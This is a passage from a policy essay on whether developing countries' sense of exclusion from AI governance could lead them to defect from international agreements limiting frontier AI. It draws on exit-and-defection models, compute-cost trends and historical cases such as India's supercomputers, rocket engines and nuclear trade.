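- more partnerships to build capacity, including among developing countries
- mandatory technology transfer, along with training
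- support for open-source AI, so that countries can adapt models and avoid dependence on one supplier
- regulations that work together without being identical
- a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation

The last demand, for a place in the kind of technical work that the network of safety institutes does, is the most relevant to frontier AI. Kenya is the only developing country in that network. The sixth demand would suit India because it lets each country set its own rules. The South Centre did not have to choose between India's position and Mottley's, as treaty negotiators would, and its statement does not commit its members.

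The other statement came from the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries. They share the governments' sense of exclusion and express it more strongly. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they argue that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy and has strengthened neocolonial patterns of development. They say people in the South supply poorly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI but have no power over it. The groups blame Chinese companies as well as American ones, whereas in his speech to the Council, Dar praised China's plan for a new AI organisation.

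The networks also want restrictions on their own governments. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that they want a worldwide halt to the sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights, such as spyware, autonomous weapons, social scoring and remote biometric recognition. Governments are the main customers for most of these. Mexico, for example, was an early buyer of the Pegasus phone spyware. A government that demands a voice for its people in Geneva may also be using such tools on them.

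The South Centre and the networks also differ on data. The South Centre wants countries to control it, whereas the networks want communities to have rights over how others use their data, with protection for collective privacy. Under the South Centre's approach, a health ministry could license its patients' records to a foreign AI company and count this as a success for national sovereignty, but the networks' approach would give the patients and their communities a claim against the ministry.

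Civil society also wants AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which broadly means avoiding serious harm even before anyone has proved it will happen. Shettima and Milei argued nearly the opposite. The two sides are closer on money. The networks propose a global facility for public compute, which researchers in developing countries could use through a network of AI centres, and the South Centre wants more finance for compute.

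The networks would base cooperation on "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which all countries share a duty but richer ones do more. The principle works well for deciding who pays for infrastructure, but it would be risky as a rule for testing models, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether a rich or a poor country produced it.

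### Fudan University's four types

Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote *The Differentiated Global South* (2026) for the World AI Conference in July. They sort countries into four types by what they are able to do and what they want from AI governance. They measure ability in five areas, including infrastructure, skills and regulation, and judge aims from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of cooperation. Their explanation gives more weight to ability because it limits which policies a government can choose.

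| Type | Examples | Statements in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Nigeria and Cameroon fit; South Africa asked for a part in making the rules |
| Rule-balancing, which adopts outside rules for safety and compliance | ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Malaysia objected to decisions made elsewhere; Laos stressed local capacity |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia | India fits; Saudi Arabia stressed its training and research centres |
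| External-embedding, which works mainly through existing regional and global bodies | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Barbados wanted every state to shape the rules |

India's position matches its type almost word for word. The Caribbean's fit is less obvious, because Mottley made the clearest demand for a part in writing the rules, while countries with little technical capacity might be expected to take their rules from others. Her demand can still fit the type, since a small state has the most to gain from a body where it counts as much as a large one. Barbados cannot bargain with chips or a big market, but it has one vote in the General Assembly, as India does. India has other ways of getting what it wants, which may be why Jaishankar asked for freedom instead.

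ASEAN fits less well as a single example, since Malaysia and Laos stressed different things. The typology also has no obvious place for Milei, because it does not separate governments that want their own rules from those that want hardly any. It has no category for views on pacing either, where Pakistan and Nigeria differ most. These objections are limited, though, because Cai and Guan classify countries mainly by policies and resources, which change more slowly than speeches.

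They conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become a "third pole" in AI governance soon. They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. The September statements support this. Bangladesh, Cameroon and India could easily agree on cheaper computing power without settling whether anyone should slow frontier AI development.

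Cai and Guan's other main conclusion, that inclusion depends on providing capability rather than seats, is more doubtful. They argue that a country that cannot evaluate a model gains little from signing a declaration, which is a fair criticism of the summits. But having capability does not give a country authority, as Malaysia found with its data centres. The argument also serves China's interests, because China can offer developing countries models and training without giving them any control over what its companies build.

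### How much can speeches show?

Almost all the evidence so far consists of speeches and prepared statements. These are good evidence of what a government is willing to say in public, and sometimes of a real difference between governments, since Milei and Mottley could hardly have meant the same thing. But they are weak evidence of how much a government cares, because it gives up nothing by speaking, the Assembly asks speakers to keep to fifteen minutes, and a minister may mention AI mainly because everyone else is doing so. The quoted countries are also not a random sample of the 128, because journalists choose striking lines.

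The concessions a government makes are a better test of what it wants. Hasan objected to Malaysia's role as a host in September, but by early December his prime minister had accepted US conditions on American chip companies. The complaint may have been sincere, but it did not outweigh the investment. Budgets and votes on binding rules would provide more evidence of this kind.

Surveys could measure the perception of exclusion if they included the right question. The Zindi survey of African AI practitioners measured a shortage of computing power, not a sense of exclusion. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported an Ipsos poll in which 80% of respondents in Indonesia, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. That may help explain why a politician in Abuja expects optimism about AI to win votes. But people can look forward to using AI and still resent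 having no say over it, and online polls in poorer countries reach mostly urban, educated people. To find out whether governments feel excluded, researchers would have to ask the officials who attend these meetings whether anything they said had changed the text, and repeat the question over several years.

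## When would exclusion lead a country to defect, and how much would it matter?

A government can resent an AI agreement for years without leaving it. Malaysia, for example, objected to others making decisions about AI but accepted US chip conditions because its prime minister saw no alternative. A country with no alternative will usually tolerate a lot, so predicting whether it will defect requires looking at its alternatives as well as its complaints.

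### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) applies his ideas to international institutions and notes that the possibility of exit can make voice more effective. India's complaints about AI should therefore carry more weight than Malawi's, whatever their merits, because losing the Indian market would hurt American companies more.

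Governments mostly use exit to bargain. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. By some calculations, governments carried out about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of the countries that left came back. In 2018, for example, Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and stayed.

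Countries were more likely to leave if their preferences had diverged from other members' or if they were losing power relative to others. A rising country has a reason to wait, because it can expect to bargain from a stronger position later. This suggests India is somewhat less likely to defect. But India has already waited decades for a permanent seat on the Security Council, and it may stop waiting if an agreement offers no way to renegotiate.

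The count covers only formal withdrawals from treaty-based organisations, so it would not include a country that never signed an AI agreement, or one that signed and secretly broke the rules.

### A condition for staying

A country has reason to stay in an agreement as long as

B − C > O − P

where B is the benefit of membership, C is the cost of complying, O is the outside option and P is the penalty for leaving. B should include only what the country would lose by leaving. If an agreement makes the whole world safer and would go on doing so without Peru, that safety gives Peru no reason to remain a member.

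Membership gives an imaginary middle-income country chips and models worth $10 billion a year, and compliance costs it $4 billion a year. Outside, it could get older chips and open-weight models worth $3 billion a year, but other members would impose penalties worth $2 billion a year. Its government also resents rules it had no part in writing and would give up $2 billion a year to be free of them, which adds to the cost of staying. Later, a new supplier offers better chips without conditions, raising the value of the chips and models available outside from $3 billion to $7 billion a year.

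| Situation | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resentment, old suppliers | 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Stay |
| Resentment, old suppliers | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Stay |
| No resentment, new supplier | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Stay |
| Resentment, new supplier | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Leave |

In this example, the country leaves only when it is both resentful and has a new supplier. Before the supplier arrived, an outsider would have seen a compliant member and might have concluded that the country would not act on its complaints.

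The other members could keep the country from leaving by raising the value of staying, or lowering the value of leaving, by more than 1. They could offer cheaper chips, relax a rule, or give it enough of a say to remove most of the resentment. They could also raise the penalty from 2 to 4, though the threat might cause more resentment.

Real governments do not have such numbers, and they cannot be sure that a new supplier will last. Many would probably hedge first, remaining members while buying some of their chips elsewhere.

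### How large are the penalties?

Leaving a treaty measurably harms a country's relations with the other members. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* covers multilateral treaties registered with the UN from 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally only 572 times. For the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, Schmidt compared how often other countries ratified agreements with that state before and after it left. The treaty's other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. Countries outside the treaty did not react similarly, although they also knew about the withdrawal.

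A drop of 7.9% would not deter a government that had a good outside option, though Schmidt found larger effects when an exit attracted more attention. For AI, the difference between members and non-members may matter more. Leaving a small agreement would offend fewer members. If only the United States and a dozen allies belonged, a country that left would lose some goodwill in Washington and Tokyo but probably very little in Nairobi or Dhaka.

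*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) considers whether a treaty's members would carry out a threat to punish. No world government enforces treaties, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning countries must prefer joining to staying out, and members must want to impose the punishment when it is due.

In his model, each country either cooperates or defects. Suppose that cooperating costs a country 2.5, and that each country that cooperates gives a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If there are three countries and all cooperate, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one then defects, the other two would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 if they kept cooperating, so they would rather stop, and all three would get 0. The first country can foresee this, so it does not defect.

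With ten countries cooperating, each gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. If one defects, the other nine still get 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 each by continuing to cooperate and nothing by stopping. They will therefore continue, and the defector will get 9 instead of 7.5. A threat to stop cooperating is not credible because the agreement is so valuable to the countries that remain. Barrett concludes that nearly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small. An earlier paper, Barrett (1994), similarly found that environmental agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

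Karp and Simon (2012) showed that this conclusion depends on particular assumptions about costs and benefits, and that under others a large coalition can hold together even when the potential gains are large. Barrett's model also treats countries as identical and assumes that nobody can keep outsiders from enjoying the benefits. AI differs on both counts. The United States and China dominate AI computing, so a limit on training would not need ten equal partners. Members of an AI agreement could also refuse to sell chips and models to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Suppliers would lose sales, but they could punish a country without restarting a dangerous race.

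Refusing to supply technology is also what many developing countries are complaining about, and the threat works only against countries that have something to lose. Indonesia imports advanced chips on a large scale and might change its behaviour to keep getting them. The US already presumes that it will refuse chip export licences for the DRC, so the DRC would lose little more access to chips by staying out of an agreement.

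Barrett also argues that a treaty strong enough to stop countries from leaving needs nothing more to stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. That is true if the other members notice. A country that cheats in secret keeps the benefits of membership without complying, and is penalized only if it is caught. In the example above, compliance cost 4. If the chance of being caught were 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 20 to deter cheating, because 20% of 20 is 4. A country also needs no outside option to cheat in secret, so an agreement could keep all its members and still fail because it lacked inspections.

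### Moving to another institution

A dissatisfied country can also turn to another institution without leaving the ones it belongs to. Morse and Keohane describe two ways of doing this. In "regime shifting", a group of states or other actors moves an issue to an existing body whose rules suit them better. In "competitive regime creation", they set up a new body to challenge the old one.

Whether a challenge occurs depends on whether the group has an outside option, whether others believe it would use it, and whether someone with a veto blocks reform. If the group has no outside option, the existing institution carries on. If it has a credible one and no one vetoes reform, the institution will normally adapt. A rival arrangement becomes possible when the group has an outside option but others think it is bluffing or a veto player blocks reform. A credible outside option may therefore improve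 an institution instead of splitting it.

The UN's terrorist sanctions show why it matters whether a threat to defect is believed. The Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people on its list, but gave those people no proper hearing. Sweden objected in 2002, when three of its citizens were on the list, but the Council made only minor changes over the following years. Then in 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the regulation that applied the sanctions throughout the EU. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review cases, and it strengthened the office in 2011 after a second adverse ruling. Critics had made much the same complaint about unfair procedure all along, but after the 2008 ruling they could make the list unworkable in 27 countries.

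Few developing countries have that kind of power over AI. Morse and Keohane expect coalitions of weak states to mount mostly symbolic challenges, though these may change opinion over time. In 1976, for instance, the UN General Assembly criticised the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for lending to South Africa. The Assembly could not stop the loans, but its criticism may have contributed to later restrictions. A General Assembly resolution on frontier AI might have a similarly slow effect. A country that hosts large data centres can act faster by refusing to let inspectors in.

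A rival institution need not mean a permanent break either. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that because such challenges are costly, they show that a dissatisfied group is serious. The two sides may then reach an agreement that leaves both better off than the deadlock did.

### Does fair procedure make people accept an institution?

Survey experiments offer some evidence about how much a fairer procedure might reduce resentment. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) surveyed about 5,700 people online in late 2016 for *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, with roughly 1,400 to 1,600 each from Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read one sentence describing an international organisation and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading a sentence.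 The experiment had three rounds, on the UN's handling of military conflicts, its handling of climate change, and the IMF.

The table shows how much each description raised average confidence over all three rounds. The content of the sentences comes from the round on military conflicts.

| What participants read about the UN | Increase in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in affected countries | 0.528 |
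| It responds on time | 0.460 |
| It holds its meetings in public | 0.425 |
| Its interventions benefit everyone equally | 0.383 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.368 |
| All countries have an equal say in its decisions | 0.256 |

Barbados and Pakistan were asking for an equal say in 2026. An equal say had the smallest effect of the six, and would move someone from, for example, 5.0 to about 5.3. All six effects were statistically significant when the researchers combined the rounds, but the effect of an equal say was not significant for conflict, climate or the IMF separately, where the samples were smaller.

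The real effect could be larger. Dellmuth and colleagues point out that participants saw a single sentence once, and that people generally react more strongly to bad news than to good news. Nobody in the experiment read that their own country had no say. Some participants may also not have believed the sentence about the UN, since five countries have vetoes in the Security Council. The published averages combine all four countries, so they do not show whether South Africans and Filipinos cared more about an equal say than Germans and Americans did.

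A separate team tested whether people object when their country gives up control. In February 2016, it surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about a "Global Climate Conference", a fictional name for the real UN climate talks. Participants read that the conference decided either by consensus or by majority vote, and that its decisions took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. They were asked whether the conference served an important role and whether it should continue to make decisions.

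Giving the conference more power made no significant difference on either question. For the first question, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the most and least powerful versions ran from −13 to +5 percentage points in the United States and from −3 to +15 in Germany, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People who considered the conference democratic and effective were more likely to consider it legitimate, but this is only a correlation, and people who like an institution may rate it highly on every quality.

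These findings suggest that giving every country a vote would slightly improve an AI body's public standing, and that speed, openness and results would probably help at least as much. They are a weaker guide to governments, which decide whether to leave. A survey respondent gives up nothing by choosing 6 instead of 5, whereas a trade minister may be putting a chip supply at risk, and neither experiment measured whether anyone obeyed a rule. Officials already know who has a vote, so they would learn nothing new from a sentence about it. They may also value a vote more than the public does, because they can trade it for something else. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021), in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, surveyed 860 elite individuals in several countries, partly because there was so little research on what such people think of international organisations.

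### The arithmetic of a long agreement

Suppose that 20 countries could each do serious harm by leaving an agreement, and that each has the same small chance, p, of leaving in any year. If the countries decide independently, the chance that none of them leaves over a given number of years is

(1 − p)<sup>20 × years</sup>

| Yearly chance that each country leaves | Chance that none leaves in 5 years | Chance that none leaves in 30 years |
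|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 55% |
| 0.04% | 96% | 79% |

If the yearly risk of defection is 1%, an agreement has a fair chance of staying intact through a five-year emergency but almost no chance of lasting thirty years. Reducing that risk to 0.1% makes a modest difference over five years and a very large one over thirty. A government that wants a short pause can therefore reasonably worry less about resentment than one that wants a permanent regime.

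The lowest rate comes from a rough calculation with Schmidt's figures. The 572 exits are 0.77% of the 74,255 ratifications. If the average ratification had been in force for twenty years, which is a guess, about 0.04% of them ended in exit each year. The rate would probably be higher for an AI agreement. Many treaties require little of their members, and the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whom Barrett discusses, argued that states comply so often because they avoid agreements that require much. A limit on training frontier models would require a great deal of any country able to train one.

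The assumption of independence matters too. At the opposite extreme, all 20 countries would always leave together, still with a 1% chance each year. The chance that none leaves in thirty years would then be 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 74%, instead of 0.2%. The average number of leavers is about five in both cases, but if countries decide independently, a few will almost certainly leave at different times, whereas if they move together, the agreement will most likely stay whole, with a 26% chance that it collapses.

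Reality lies somewhere in between, since a new chip supplier or a war would affect many countries at once. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawals cluster in periods of geopolitical turmoil, though one country's exit does not normally set off others. Where it does, the table's figures still hold, because they cover only the first departure.

Nobody knows the true exit rate, and this uncertainty also changes the answer. If 1% and 0.1% seem equally likely, the chance of thirty years without an exit is the average of 0.2% and 55%, or about 28%. Using the average rate of 0.55% instead gives only 4%, which is too pessimistic.

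An agreement can survive a member's exit. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals generally bring organisations to an end. In an earlier version, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, they argued that the danger rises when a larger share of the members leave or when a key member does. But an AI agreement could survive as an organisation and still fail at its purpose if one country outside it could cause a disaster on its own.

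### What harm could a defector do?

Today most developing countries could do little direct harm by defecting from a limit on training, because they could not train a frontier model. Malaysia or Brazil might host a training run for a foreign company, and any country might shelter people who misuse an open-weight model. A country that defects in any other way needs compute, but the amount it needs to reach a given level of ability is falling.

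Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold each year, as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would, after five years, take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>

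Performing 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100 chips would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million, assuming the chips run at 40% of peak speed and rent for $2 to $3 an hour each, as they did in 2025. The smaller run would cost $18,000 to $27,000, and a single H100 could finish it in about a year.

This is too uncertain to be read as a forecast, because the sixfold figure rests on three families of Llama models whose estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. After five years, those rates would put the requirement anywhere from 10<sup>26</sup> operations down to about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a much slower rate in older data. The compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, the run would still need about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>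 operations after five years.

Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to check. If some methods work only at large scale, a small cluster will never match what a large one does today. The estimate covers only the final training run, not failed experiments or staff. A defector would also have to know the better methods, which companies may keep secret. But it might save effort by training its model on a stronger model's answers, and the estimate leaves out models made that way.

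The small number of chip makers limits defectors as long as they need many chips, because a few governments can block a country's next order of 50,000 processors, though they cannot recall the ones it already has. The US threshold for renting chips to certain foreign companies is about 760 H100s, which would currently take about ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If training methods became six times more efficient each year, the methods available in two years would let the same chips train an equally capable model in three and a half months. Controls on chips would then delay a particular capability by a few years at most, unless governments kept lowering the threshold.

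Larger developers would meanwhile have improved too. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, while better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year for a developer whose compute stayed the same. Such a developer would fall another 0.25 units behind each year, or 1.25 units over five years, which is somewhat more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. These rates are from 2025 and uncertain, but they show how a country could become far more capable than it is today and still fall further behind.

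How reassuring this is depends on the danger. If the danger is one country gaining military superiority over the others, relative position matters, and a small defector can be safely ignored for a long time. The leaders could also use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before a weaker model exploited them, as Project Glasswing's partners did. Biological weapons are harder to defend against this way, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is just as dangerous after better models exist, and defenders may need years to produce and distribute a vaccine.

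For dangers of that kind, falling costs would also make long agreements less likely to hold. If almost any state could train the model in question, about 190 countries would have to comply instead of 20. Even if each had only a 0.1% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that none defected in thirty years would be 0.3%. By then many companies and private groups could afford the training too, so an agreement would depend on each government's willingness to police its own territory, and a country could fail to do that without announcing that it had left.

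## What did countries do when earlier technology regimes shut them out?

Whether an agreement lasts depends heavily on how soon a country can find an alternative to it, and earlier technology controls offer some evidence of how long that takes. Some governments that could not get computers, rocket engines, reactor fuel or vaccines on acceptable terms took from four years to several decades to change their position, while others never tried.

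### India's supercomputers

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. US officials feared that Indian scientists would also use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so the two governments negotiated over safeguards. Washington wanted Americans to operate the machine and to be able to inspect it without warning, but India objected on grounds of sovereignty. Washington had dropped both demands by December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

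The United States refused to sell India some Cray supercomputers but not others, though people often say it refused to sell any. In November 1987 an Indian minister told parliament that Washington would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the more powerful XMP-24 (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). The XMP-14 went to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996).

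India never received the second Cray supercomputer it tried to buy, which was for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built the $10 million machine, but officials in Washington argued for two years about how to keep it out of weapons work, and India withdrew in December 1992. This account comes from a 1993 news report by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

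By then India had a supercomputer of its own. The government decided on the project in 1987 and set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988, with about $12 million for three years. C-DAC delivered its machine, PARAM, in August 1991, on time and within budget, according to Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*. Its engineers linked 256 cheap processors, which shared out each calculation. Each could in theory perform 4.25 million operations a second, so together they could perform

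256 × 4.25 million ≈ 1.1 billion

In real applications PARAM reached 100 to 200 million, or 10% to 20% of that peak. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had ordered, but if he was comparing peak speeds, the practical advantage was probably much smaller. PARAM was certainly cheaper, at $350,000, and C-DAC had sold 30 by 1996, four of them abroad.

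Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade policy for Cray and was concerned about lost sales, complained that the US government had "essentially created competition". Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, wanted to make weapons development more difficult, and he thought the policy had been vindicated because it had forced India to build its own machine.

Patnaik confirms that delays in getting the Cray were a major motive for PARAM. But C-DAC succeeded so quickly because parallel computing had just become practical and it could import the processors, first from the British firm Inmos and later from Intel. Linked processors also lacked the traits that had let the United States control exports of earlier supercomputers. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that American controls worked until the mid-to-late 1980s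 because early supercomputers were large, rare and dependent on support from their makers.

The United States relaxed its controls in 1993, when it raised the official threshold for a supercomputer from 195 million theoretical operations a second to 2 billion. American computer makers had lobbied hard for this, so India's PARAM supercomputer was at most a minor cause. PARAM did not make India independent in chips either. C-DAC's PARAM Siddhi-AI, installed in 2020, runs on Nvidia processors.

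### India's rocket engine

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) waited much longer for a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns extremely cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen. ISRO needed the engine to put two-tonne communications satellites into high orbits. In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell ISRO two complete rocket stages and the technology to make more, according to the Indian magazine Frontline.

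The sale conflicted with the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which the G7 countries had agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of rockets that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. India had no part in writing the regime's guidelines. The United States had begun seeking the other G7 members' agreement in late 1982 (Speier 1995, *The Missile Technology Control Regime*).

On May 11, 1992, the United States banned trade and government contracts with India's ISRO and Russia's Glavkosmos for two years (US State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992)). Ballistic missiles do not use cryogenic engines, but US officials worried that India would learn skills it could use in missiles, such as fitting rocket stages together.

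In 1993 Washington agreed to buy $400 million of Russian goods and services for the space station and to let Russia launch commercial satellites. In return Russia, which was short of money, dropped the technology transfer and sold India extra finished rocket stages instead, for a total of seven.

ISRO began developing its own cryogenic engine and stage in 1994. The first flight failed in April 2010, according to *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (Lok Sabha, 2010), a government answer to India's lower house. On January 5, 2014, the engine put a 1,982-kilogram satellite into its intended orbit (Lok Sabha, *Cryogenic Technology*, 2014).

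In the late 1980s, ISRO estimated that it would need about 15 years to develop the engine by itself and six with imported technology. If the Soviet transfer had gone to plan, an Indian-made engine might have been ready in 1997, 17 years earlier than it was. The sanctions probably caused only part of that delay, because even the Russians' own stages were unreliable. ISRO flew six of them, only two of the launches succeeded, and the Russian stage caused two of the four failures.

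ISRO's earlier decisions also slowed it down. Its engineers started on cryogenic propulsion in 1971, but the agency abandoned the work a few years later. In the 1970s it turned down a French offer of engine technology at a thousandth of the price France asked a decade later.

The controls did not stop India from developing military missiles either, including the long-range Agni series, which does not need cryogenic engines. India joined the MTCR in June 2016, even though it had already built a cryogenic engine without the group's help. The government told parliament that it expected membership to ease access to high technology for the space programme (Lok Sabha's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (2016)).

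### India and nuclear trade

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose to hold a discreet meeting of the most advanced suppliers rather than a large public conference on nuclear exports (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, 2014). Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. French diplomats worried from the start that countries without nuclear industries would see it as a "cartel".

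In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to require "full-scope safeguards". Members would sell reactors and fuel to a country only if it put all its nuclear sites under international inspection, though the five recognised nuclear powers were exempt. India would have had to give up its weapons programme to qualify, and it refused.

India instead developed reactors from the Canadian design and learned to make its own heavy water and fuel. This was slow and expensive. Until the mid-1990s, Indian reactors produced a smaller share of their potential output than those in most other countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. That share reached 85% in 2001–02, then fell to 40% in 2008 because India was short of uranium. The restrictions reduced India's electricity supply but did not stop its weapons programme, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.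 George Vest, an American official who helped to set up the group, had recognised that its guidelines could not prevent a country from developing weapons by itself.

On September 6, 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to let its members trade with India's inspected civilian nuclear sites (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). In return, India promised to separate its civilian sites from its military ones, accept inspections at the civilian sites, control its exports, and not transfer technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel (*India NSG Exemption*, 2008). India kept its nuclear weapons, and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh welcomed the end of its "decades long isolation" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008).

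India's complaints alone did not end its isolation, which had lasted 34 years. The United States, which had led the effort to exclude India, proposed the waiver and pressed others to accept it because it wanted India as a partner in Asia as China grew stronger, and because American companies hoped to sell reactors.

By July 2017, 14 reactors were running at full capacity on imported uranium. But nuclear power supplied only about 3% of India's electricity in 2024. Capacity was 7,425 megawatts, still below the 8,000 that India's nuclear pioneer Homi Bhabha had promised by 1980. India's slow building after 2008 suggests that exclusion was not the main obstacle. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, accepts that sanctions caused long delays but also blames high capital costs, land disputes, heavy interest payments and the practice of building reactors one or two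 at a time. A 2010 Indian law on accident liability then discouraged foreign suppliers, and India replaced it only in December 2025.

India is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 2016 bid failed because it has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). ORF (2018), an Indian think tank, notes that China's position had shifted since the group granted India a waiver.

### Complaints inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

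The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is an unequal bargain. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build them and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not keep their promise to pursue disarmament. Much of this complaint is fair, since about 12,000 warheads remain worldwide and none of the five has a plan to give up its own. The total has fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but it is hard to know how much the treaty contributed, because the United States and Russia made most of the cuts, largely for their own reasons and through agreements with each other.

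The Indian waiver gave these states another grievance. They had accepted inspection of all their nuclear sites, but India then gained access to civilian nuclear trade without accepting the same. The National Security Archive calls this an exception that "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

Despite grievances such as the slow pace of disarmament, almost every member has stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Around 190 states belong, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. It did so because it wanted nuclear weapons for its own security, not because disarmament was slow. Most other members never wanted a bomb, so they gave up little by joining, and they benefited if the treaty kept their neighbours from building one.

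States frustrated with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty responded by creating a second treaty. After three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, 122 states voted in July 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. It took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 parties. South Africa and Mexico were among its leading supporters, but so were Austria and Ireland, and campaign groups did much to organise the effort, so it did not come only from developing countries.

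The treaty followed 47 years of frustration, but so far it is another agreement among countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, and the treaty has not led to the dismantling of any warheads. This is close to what Morse and Keohane would predict for a coalition of weak states, whose challenges tend to be symbolic at first. The ban may still make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time.

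### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Indonesia had samples of new flu viruses that richer countries needed. For decades, governments had sent such samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories used them to track mutations and prepare vaccines. Drug companies received the samples free and sold the vaccines at prices that many of the supplying countries could not afford.

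At the end of 2006 Indonesia, which had suffered a severe outbreak of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sharing samples of the virus. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). Without the samples, scientists could not properly track a virus that might cause a pandemic.

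Fidler finds it plausible that no treaty then in force required Indonesia to share virus samples. But Indonesia also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries rights over their genetic resources. Fidler considers the convention a poor fit because it is meant to help countries conserve those resources, whereas everyone wanted to eradicate bird flu. The United States argued that new WHO health regulations, due to take effect in June 2007, would oblige countries to share viruses. Those regulations require countries to provide "public health information" but do not expressly require them to share samples.

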